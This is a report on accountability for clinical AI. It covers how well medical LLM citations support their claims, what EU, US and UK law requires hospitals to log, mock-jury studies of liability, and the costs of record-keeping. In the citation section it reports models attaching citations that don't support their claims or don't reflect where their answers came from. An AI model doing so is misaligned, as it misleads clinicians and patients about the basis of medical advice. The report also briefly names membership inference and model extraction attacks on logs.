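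*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Most citations from models that can search now point to real sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found this in an audit of three models, but two AI judges estimated that 11% to 16% of the real papers didn't support the claim. Models do far worse when they cite from memory. In *Med-V1* (2026), when researchers asked GPT-5 to give the PubMed number of each source directly, the real articles it cited failed to support the claim even partly 85.7% of the time.

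Other studies measured in more detail how well cited sources support answers. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on common medical questions. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues) reports on a research competition in which experts judged the citations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to back every claim with an exact quotation from a clinical guideline. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results.

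| Study | What the researchers tested | How often the sources gave support |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 7 models, 800 questions | 10% to 50% of whole answers, fully |
| Gupta and colleagues | 17 competition entries, 30 questions | 23% to 92% of citations |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 models, 222 questions | 13% to 78% of claims, fully |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, 3,611 health questions | About 57% of cited statements |

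The figures aren't directly comparable, because one unsupported sentence is enough to fail a whole answer. The wide ranges do show that the choice of system matters a great deal. The figure for AI Overviews is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%), because it comes from a classifier and the researchers had to adjust for its errors. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which wasn't on any of the cited pages.

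Many claims that aren't fully supported by their quotations are still supported by the source. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 provided exact quotations for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. Most of the rest had partial support. For instance, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, but its quotation gave only the dose, not the week. When an AI judge searched the guideline sections that the model had read, it found full support for 85% of the claims. Better quoting could therefore solve much of the problem. But the researchers had used another AI model to write the questions from those guidelines, so the tested models would probably do worse on questions the guidelines don't cover.

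Source support doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a cited guideline may be out of date, and a claim can be correct without a supporting source. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well sources supported an overview and how accurate it was by doctors' criteria. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. One possible explanation is that the model writes its answer from what it learned in training and then finds sources to match. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss that makes this more plausible. They examined the inner workings of a retrieval-based model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A citation may therefore give a doctor something to check without showing where the answer came from.

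Doctors' opinions of a system's sources can't replace checking those sources. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, a specialist medical tool, and three general models. The physicians rated OpenEvidence highest for both source quality and ease of verification. But in the main analysis they saw the answers without the citations, and they typically submitted their ratings after about two minutes. Physicians who saw the citations gave similar ratings. Agreement between physicians on ease of verification was only slightly better than chance. OpenEvidence created the surveys and emailed them to the physicians.

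To make a cited answer traceable, a hospital should store the passages that the software gave the model, not just links to them, because web pages and guidelines change. A reviewer could then check whether the passages supported the advice and whether the model had left out an important warning. For the sepsis patient, the omitted warning might be a line in the guideline about giving less fluid to people with heart failure.

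## What the law requires to be recorded

Most of the records described so far are voluntary, including logs of every input, copies of the screen and daily fingerprints sent to a regulator. Separate rules on AI, medical devices, patient files and compensation set the legal requirements for records, many of which were written before AI was common in hospitals.

### Logging and oversight under the EU's AI Act

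The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It divides duties between the "provider", usually the company that developed the system, and the "deployer", here the hospital. Its logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. That includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and almost certainly the model in the invented case. A program that only turns a consultation into a visit note may not be a medical device, in which case the logging duties may not apply to it.

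Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the amended text. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to finding risks, to the company's monitoring after sale or to the hospital's monitoring. For medical systems, the article doesn't mention inputs, outputs or model versions. A company might argue that an entry such as "22:00, model ran, no alarm" is enough. A regulator could reply that the Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the log for a model that depends on blood tests must show how old they were. Until a standard or a court settles this, nobody can be sure that the log would contain the lactate result.

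Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant to the system's purpose, which a 20-hour-old blood test might not be. Neither article requires a record of what the overseers did on a particular night.

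Articles 19 and 26 require the company and the hospital to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Regulators can demand the company's logs, and the hospital must also cooperate with them. The company must keep its technical documentation, which describes the system and its version, for ten years after the system goes on sale. Breaches of the main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

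### How the 2026 amendments changed the timing and reach

None of these logging and oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start for the first high-risk systems in August 2026 and for medical devices a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for medical devices to 2 August 2028, and the date for uses that the Act lists separately in Annex III, such as emergency triage, to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready.

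Many devices will be exempt for longer. A company that sells the first unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore still buy a system with no logging in 2029. It isn't clear whether retraining a system's AI on new data counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which would help patients in public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

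The European Commission could also reduce these duties before they start. By 2 August 2027, it must decide where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those areas. This power covers Articles 12, 14 and 19, but not Article 26. A hospital would therefore still have to keep its logs for six months, but it might have fewer to keep if the Commission relaxed the requirement to produce them.

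A separate reform might go further. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to the section of the AI Act for products that the Act mostly leaves to their own laws. The 2026 amendments did this for machinery but not for medical devices. On 3 December 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law. It wants the Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices instead, along with rules for health institutions on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. This is only a committee's position, so the final law could be quite different.

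### What a patient can ask for

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that are based on systems listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The health-related systems in Annex III are those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, those that set the price of health insurance, and those that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients. The right doesn't cover medical devices as such.

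The family in the invented case would probably have no such right, because a model that monitors patients already in intensive care isn't on the list. If software in the emergency department had put the same woman at the back of the queue, she could have asked for an explanation. The amendments postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so probably no one can use the right before December 2027.

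The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, is more useful for finding the inputs to a decision than the people involved. Patients can ask for a copy of their personal data, which would normally include a stored risk score and the blood result behind it. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that customers can learn when and why someone consulted their data, but generally not which employee did so unless they need the name to exercise their rights. Patients can obtain only data that still exist, and the GDPR also bars hospitals from keeping personal data longer than necessary.

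### What happens in court if the log is missing

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products that go on sale or into service after that date and, unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, expressly treats software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

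A family that has never seen the model's records would struggle to prove this, so the directive helps claimants in two ways. First, if the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Second, in certain situations the court must presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

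Suppose the hospital in the invented case installs the model in 2027, and the patient dies. Her family sue the company. They have the chart, which shows a lactate test at 02:00, no later test and a note of low risk. That is probably enough to make their claim plausible, but the outcome depends heavily on what happened to the log.

| The 22:00 log record | Likely effect on the family's claim |
|---|---|
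| The company discloses it | The family can show that the score was low because the test was old, and argue that this is a defect |
| The company has it but withholds it | The court presumes that the model was defective |
| Nobody ever made one | No presumption follows automatically, but the family may rely on the difficulty of proving the case |
| The company deleted it after six months | Probably the same, unless another law required the company to keep it |
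| Only the hospital has it | The directive's disclosure rule doesn't reach the hospital, because it isn't the defendant |

The third row shows that a firm that records nothing could be better off than one that records everything and hides it, because a company can't disclose a log that doesn't exist. The directive partly deals with this. The court must presume a defect or its effect if the claimant can show that it is likely but the case is too technically complex to prove, even after disclosure. The family could use published findings like those from Bern, where old blood tests lowered BEACON's scores. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives a product without legally required logging as an example. Once the AI Act's logging rule applies to a device, selling it without a log would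 count against the company in court, but the rule will not yet apply to a model installed in 2027.

Presuming a defect does not settle whether it caused the death. The company could argue that the patient would have died anyway, or that the doctors knew about the breathlessness and would have made the same plan even with a higher score. An approval entry that records the consultant's reason could settle this for either side. A reason such as "Low score, so no need to repeat the lactate" would help the family, while one that did not mention the score would help the company.

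The AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs for at least six months, but a lawsuit can come years later. The family have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is liable, and the company can normally be liable for ten years after the product went on sale. A hospital that deletes its logs in the seventh month might comply with the AI Act and still destroy the best evidence in the case. Six months is arguably too short for the purpose of an intensive care model, and the hospital would be much safer keeping the logs for as long as someone can sue.

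The directive applies mainly to manufacturers. The Commission had proposed similar disclosure rules for claims based on fault, such as a negligence claim against the hospital, but withdrew them in 2025. National law fills some of the gap. German law requires whoever treats a patient to record the findings, treatments and their effects, to make any later changes to the record visible, and to keep it for ten years after treatment ends. Patients can inspect the record. If it omits a required entry about an important measure, the court presumes that nobody took that measure. If the invented case had happened in Germany, a doctor who claimed to have checked the patient again at midnight but hadn't recorded it would have to prove it. The presumption concerns what the clinicians did, so it wouldn't reveal the score.

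### Federal rules in the United States

No federal rule requires American hospitals to log the inputs and outputs of every AI model. The closest is the audit-control rule under HIPAA, the law on the privacy and security of health data. It requires hospitals and insurers to have some means to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data. The rule doesn't list the events to record, so a hospital can comply with an ordinary audit log, which wouldn't include a model's risk score. HIPAA also requires hospitals to keep certain security documents for six years, but it is disputed whether these include the raw logs.

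Patients can't normally demand the audit log, but they have a right to see records that a hospital used, even partly, to make decisions about them. A stored risk score is arguably such a record, so the family may be able to request it, but this right doesn't require the hospital to have stored the score.

An older rule does more to identify the clinician. Most hospitals treat Medicare patients, and those that do must have each entry in the medical record dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for the service. They must keep the records for at least five years, and many states require longer. The chart would therefore show the consultant's name and the time, 22:40, but only for the plan as a whole.

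Since January 2025, a federal certification rule has required companies that supply predictive models with their health-record software to describe each model to users. The description covers 31 items, including the model's purpose, types of input, testing and performance. A doctor could learn from it that the intensive care model uses lactate levels, but not that last night's level was 20 hours old. The rule also does little to document tools from other companies, which most hospitals with AI use. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed repealing these "model card" requirements. A repeal would make it harder to learn how a model was built, but it wouldn't affect logs of individual decisions, which the rule never required.

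The same rule requires a good record of human decisions, but for simpler software. Certified systems must let users give feedback on alerts based on fixed clinical rules, and must be able to export the alert, the user's action and identity, and the date and place. The record of a doctor's response can therefore be better for a drug interaction warning than for a prediction that a patient's circulation will fail. Extending the requirement to predictive models would be a modest change, since the record format already exists.

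The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software that meets certain conditions, including that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and that it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption and became more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The model in the invented case would probably still count as a device, because it analyses a stream of vital signs and a doctor may have little time to review its warnings.

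Even then, the FDA's rules don't require a record of each score. Manufacturers have to keep design records and investigate complaints. A hospital must report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to within ten working days, and keep a file on the event for two years. But someone has to suspect the device first, and in this case it gave no alert. To be exempt, software must let a clinician review the basis for its recommendations, but the company doesn't have to show that any clinician did so.

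If the family sued, they could obtain evidence through the ordinary American procedure. If the hospital should have preserved electronic records for the lawsuit but lost them because it didn't take reasonable steps, a federal court may order measures to make up for the loss. The court must find that the hospital intended to deprive the other side of the records before it can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the hospital. The hospital would probably face no penalty for routinely deleting records before anyone expected a lawsuit. Most malpractice cases go through state courts, whose rules vary.

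### State laws on human review

Several states require a person to check what AI produces. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI to help with a diagnosis or treatment to review the records it creates, following the state medical board's standards for records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Illinois allows therapists to use AI for treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves the plans.

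Other states regulate insurers, whose automated denials led to the Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits. A California law in force since January 2025 bars AI from denying care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own medical history. Insurers must let the state inspect the software and, when they refuse a request, give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgement and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

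These laws have fairly strong rules about who makes a decision, but weaker rules about proving that the person reviewed the case. A Californian denial names a person whom the patient's doctor can telephone, but the name doesn't show whether an insurer's doctor studied the case or approved the refusal in one second. Arizona's wording seems to rule out such quick approvals, but the law doesn't require insurers to record which files the director opened or for how long. A regulator would therefore have to look for other evidence, such as computer logs that the insurer happened to keep.

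### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Medical device rules require manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents. In its guidance, the General Medical Council tells doctors to record their findings, their decisions, and who made the record and when. NHS guidance is to keep most adult hospital records for eight years after the patient's last treatment. None of this specifically requires a hospital to store an AI system's inputs.

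Unlike most other rules, English safety standards for health software require the organisation that installs the software to keep a log of its hazards and appoint a clinician, called a clinical safety officer, to oversee the safety work. In the invented case, the log might show whether anyone had considered old blood results before switching the model on, and the officer would be an obvious person to ask. The officer's role is close to the named monitoring role that Thompson recommends, although the standards don't require the officer to watch individual decisions.

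### Inputs and approvers compared

The table lists the main rules and whether each one reaches the inputs behind a particular AI output and the person who approved it.

| Rule | Who records what | For how long | Who may see it | Inputs? | Approver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs (devices from August 2028) | Company and hospital: automatic logs of events | At least 6 months | Regulators | Not expressly | No |
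| AI Act, technical documents (devices from August 2028) | Company: how it built and tested the system | 10 years | Regulators | No | No |
| German treatment records | Hospital or doctor: findings and treatment | 10 years | Patient | If in the chart | Not expressly |
| HIPAA audit controls | Hospitals and insurers: activity in systems with patient data | Disputed for raw logs | Hospital, federal investigators | No | Usually a login |
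| Medicare hospital records | Hospital: dated, timed and authenticated entries | At least 5 years | Patient, inspectors | If in the chart | Signer of the plan |
| US certification rule | Health-record company: description of its predictive models | No period for single decisions | Users | Types only | No |
| FDA incident files | Hospital: suspected device-related deaths and serious injuries | 2 years | FDA | If the investigation finds them | No |
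| California insurance denials | Insurer: professional responsible for the denial | Not set by the AI provisions | Treating doctor, regulator | Regulator can inspect the tool | By name |
| UK professional and NHS guidance | Doctor: findings, decisions and author | Usually 8 years | Patient, regulators | If in the chart | Author of the entry |

As of December 2026, the law is better at identifying a person than at preserving an AI system's inputs, mostly because ordinary rules on medical records have long required doctors to record their names with what they do. In the invented case, an American family could be fairly sure of finding the consultant's name, but would find the 22:00 score and the age of its data only if the hospital had chosen to keep them. The AI Act should narrow this gap in Europe from 2028 if regulators interpret "traceability" to include inputs and the Commission doesn't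 relax the rule first.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the rules mostly identify whoever signed last and rarely the people who chose the alarm settings or designed the screen. A signature is also weak evidence of a proper review. The AI Act, Texas, Illinois and Arizona all require some form of human oversight or review, but they don't specify how to record the way it was done. Another Californian law gives clinics a direct incentive to claim a review. When clinics send patients AI-written messages about their health, they must include a notice that AI wrote them unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, but the law doesn't require clinics to keep evidence of the review.

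The law requires more in at least one area. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the AI Act generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The system's log must identify both people and include the input data that led to the match. A similar rule for the intensive care model would preserve the lactate result and name the consultant, but it wouldn't record what the consultant had checked.

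## What record-keeping costs clinicians and patients

A hospital may record more than the law requires, and doing so would help the family in the invented case. But some of the extra records take up clinicians' time, and most of them put patients' data in one more place. Extra records can also change decisions, because a doctor who expects a lawyer to read the log may choose differently.

### How recording changes the work

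Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, argue that organisations often have to rearrange work before they can record it, and that the rearrangement has effects nobody intended. They call this accountability capture. The idea comes from Philip Agre, who pointed out in 1993 that computers can track an activity only after someone has divided it into steps that a computer can recognise. Agre described five phases. On a ward where the hospital wants to record how doctors respond to risk scores, they might go like this:

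1. Analysis: managers study how doctors use the scores and choose events to record, such as opening, accepting or rejecting a score.
2. Articulation: they decide how these events fit together. A doctor opens the score, accepts or rejects it, gives a reason and signs the plan.
3. Imposition: the hospital makes doctors work in that order, perhaps by blocking the signature until they have chosen "accept" or "reject".
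4. Instrumentation: software logs each click with a name and a time, and doctors begin to adapt to what it logs.
5. Elaboration: managers analyse the logs, combine them with other data such as staff rotas, and adjust the categories or set targets.

The record can start to diverge from the work at the articulation phase. In the invented case, the consultant first heard about the score from the junior doctor and never formally accepted it. If forced to choose, the consultant would probably have clicked "accept", and an inquiry might later read too much into that click. Logging tools can make this worse if they require a typed reason for rejecting a score but not for accepting it. Tired doctors will then accept more scores, and the log will show a habit that this requirement helped to create.

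Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who managed, built or used algorithmic systems at work. Of these, 87 said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping, and 47 said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. One respondent described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet targets and changed them back after the audit. A tamper-evident log would expose such changes, but it wouldn't stop a doctor from entering a convenient reason for a decision.

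The survey is weak evidence about hospitals. The researchers recruited people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays study participants. Many worked in commerce, professional services or finance, and most had five years' experience or less. The researchers asked them what they had noticed at work, but did not compare staff behaviour before and after the record-keeping began. Clinicians are also used to writing notes that a court might read, which could make them less resistant to new records or only better at writing defensively.

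### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overruled the AI

Few malpractice cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers ask people to imagine deciding one. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each person read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times higher, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

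Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The table shows the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision. (The paper misprints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07.)

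| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard | Accepts | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Rejects | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

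In both the first and third rows, the patient receives the standard dose and it harms her. The only difference is what the AI had advised. In 2020, Americans rated the doctor 1.22 points lower if the AI had recommended something else. The gap was 0.42 points in the later American sample, 0.30 among German adults, and 0.24 among German physicians, though the last gap could easily be due to chance. A record of the AI's advice can therefore make the same treatment look less reasonable. This may be fair, because contrary advice gives a doctor a reason to reconsider.

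Both research teams concluded that malpractice law may not discourage doctors from using AI and might even encourage it. That is less reassuring for a doctor who has good reason to reject the AI's advice.

Radiologists may face a larger penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases of a missed finding, one on a brain scan and one on a chest scan. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. For example, when the AI had also missed the bleeding, support for the patient fell from a half to a third if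 participants were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

The same group later tested whether participants are less likely to side with the patient when the radiologist looks at the scan before seeing the AI's answer. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of the paper, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The experiment can't show whether participants valued the independent opinion or just the second look.

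These experiments leave out much of a real trial. Participants read a short scenario and heard no competing experts. The patient always came to harm, so the results don't show how likely a doctor is to be sued.

Proof that the AI made a mistake may also protect a doctor less than expected. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided the blame for accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data. About a third gave some of the blame to the AI. When the researchers told them that an AI system can't legally bear fault, they often shifted that blame to the AI's user and the victim. None of the cases concerned a doctor, but a clinician who relies on a faulty model is in a similar position to the user.

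Hospitals also have reason to care how a record looks. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues found that people held hospitals more responsible for a harmful event, and were more inclined to complain or sue, when AI was involved. The reaction was milder when the doctor had worked interactively with the AI. A hospital might therefore encourage staff to fill the log with edits and comments, even if they haven't thought much about the AI's output.

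### The incentive to agree

Suppose software flags 100 brain scans for possible bleeding. A radiologist judges 81 of the flags to be false and is right about 80. Nobody sues over the 80 correct decisions, but the one mistake may end up in court, along with a log entry showing that the AI was right. The radiologist could avoid this by sending all 81 patients for another test. That might be worthwhile, since it would catch the missed bleed, but the choice should depend on what is best for the patients, not on how the log would look to a jury.

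Grayson Baird, a researcher on the radiology experiments, thinks radiologists already feel this pressure. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The doctor's caution then leads to unnecessary tests and worry for patients. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that doctors might be liable for ignoring AI tools that courts come to see as part of normal care, which could increase the pressure.

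Some doctors react in the opposite way. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. One worried about having to explain in a lawsuit why they had rejected a recommendation and how well they knew the guidelines behind it. But most said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. The mock-jury results suggest that disregarding it is often riskier. Mansi and Riedl cite research showing that doctors tend to misjudge their legal risks, so a log could change treatment even if no court ever used it.

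*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they fear lawsuits. When liability is high, they may use it too much, because the threat pushes AI companies to make their products more accurate.

One remedy is to record the doctor's opinion before the AI's answer appears. This helped the radiologist in the experiment but required an extra reading. But if a radiologist first writes "possible bleed" and wrongly changes it to "normal" after the AI finds nothing, the record of the first opinion could be used against them. The experiment didn't cover this situation, and according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, nobody knows whether a double reading protects radiologists when the AI misses something.

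Another remedy is to show the jury how often the AI is wrong. A hospital could calculate this from its own logs, but it would have to log both correct and incorrect AI results and find out which were which. In this case, keeping more records might protect clinicians better than keeping fewer.

### Protecting honest explanations

A hospital can also investigate the cause of an error separately from any inquiry into who is to blame. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of errors to approved safety organisations and mostly keeps those analyses out of lawsuits. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body investigates risks to patients without assigning blame, and outsiders generally need a High Court order to see what staff have told it.

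This protection might lead the consultant in the invented case to admit, "I saw the low score and stopped worrying." The hospital could then trace how the score affected the plan and redesign the screen. But the family and anyone who wants to hold the consultant responsible might never hear the admission, which is the best evidence of the score's effect.

The American law doesn't protect original records such as the patient's chart, and it probably wouldn't protect a routine AI log either. This limit is sensible, since otherwise a hospital could hide the AI's score by sending it to a safety organisation, but it means the law does little to reduce a doctor's fear of the approval entry. A doctor may speak freely in a safety review and still click "accept" on the ward because a jury would see that entry.

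### Time stamps and staff monitoring

The timestamps that help an inquiry reconstruct events on a ward also show how fast each doctor works. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that MedLog records can contain traces of clinicians' behaviour, including what a doctor does in the health record after seeing an AI output. A manager could use these records to rank doctors by how long they take over each approval. Doctors who knew this might leave notes open to look diligent, or discuss difficult cases in the corridor to keep their doubts out of the log.

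Some respondents to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues said that monitoring had made their coworkers depressed, less active or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". The researchers accept that close monitoring may be desirable in high-stakes jobs, such as piloting. Patients likewise have an interest in knowing whether a doctor approves thousands of AI outputs without reading them.

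The usual response is to restrict access to the approval records. A hospital might show managers only ward-level figures and release names only to a formal inquiry. This would protect a doctor who reads quickly, but a doctor who approves everything could go unnoticed until a patient is harmed. Letting an independent safety officer see the names would reduce that risk. Staff would still have to trust the hospital to follow its own rule, so the system should also log everyone who opens the records.

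### Patients' data in the log

To trace a decision to its inputs, a hospital has to keep those inputs. A language model's inputs may include pages of notes about a patient's mental health, pregnancies or family. A patient who told one doctor about an addiction may not expect engineers to read about it in a log of software errors. Chappidi and colleagues warn that organisations tend to collect a lot of data at first and narrow it down later, which conflicts with the common legal principle of keeping only what a specific purpose requires.

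If the log only points to clinical data, as in Bern, someone who stole the log would not get the lactate result. But the trace then depends on the clinical database, and a reviewer needs access to both systems, which an outside expert working for the family may find difficult to get.

Removing personal details protects patients too, but it can hide unfair treatment. In the Bern logs, BEACON predicted circulatory and respiratory failure less accurately for women than for men. Nobody could have discovered this from logs that omitted patients' sex. Chappidi and colleagues give a similar example from a British police force that used face recognition. To protect privacy, the system deleted the images of people it didn't recognise, which made its fairness harder to assess.

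Detailed logs can also help attackers. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person's data helped to train it. If the developer trained the model only on patients with HIV, finding that a person's data was included reveals their diagnosis. In a model extraction attack, someone collects enough inputs and outputs to build a copy of the model. A log may contain these pairs, sometimes with estimates of how much each input mattered. The logging software can also be vulnerable. In 2021, a flaw in log4j, a widely used logging tool, left many systems open to attack.

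Hospitals can limit these risks by deleting the most detailed traces early or letting very few people see them. In the invented case, they would then lose the estimate showing that the age of the lactate result had lowered the score. Engineers might still find this out by rerunning the model.

### Time spent on records

Software writes most of an AI log automatically, but clinicians have to supply the parts that show their judgement, such as their first opinion and their reasons. If a doctor makes 40 decisions with AI in a shift and spends 30 seconds explaining each one, the explanations take 20 minutes that the doctor could have spent examining patients.

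Noori and colleagues cite an estimate that manual reporting on the quality of American hospitals takes 785 hours a year per physician, or about 15 hours a week, and costs more than $15.4 billion. The estimate shows how much time a series of reasonable requests for data can take, though it doesn't cover AI logs. The sepsis report in the San Diego pilot alone has 63 steps.

Sampling can save time on routine decisions. If the software asked for a reason in a random 5% of cases, the 20 minutes would shrink to one. The hospital could still see patterns, such as doctors who regularly misunderstand a score. But most disputed decisions would then have no recorded reason, so the hospital should always ask for one when a decision is as serious as the consultant's. Doctors who see the request before they decide may take more care over those cases than over the rest, which would make the sample misleading.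 If they see it only after signing, they can't change the decision, but they may describe a more careful process than the one they followed.
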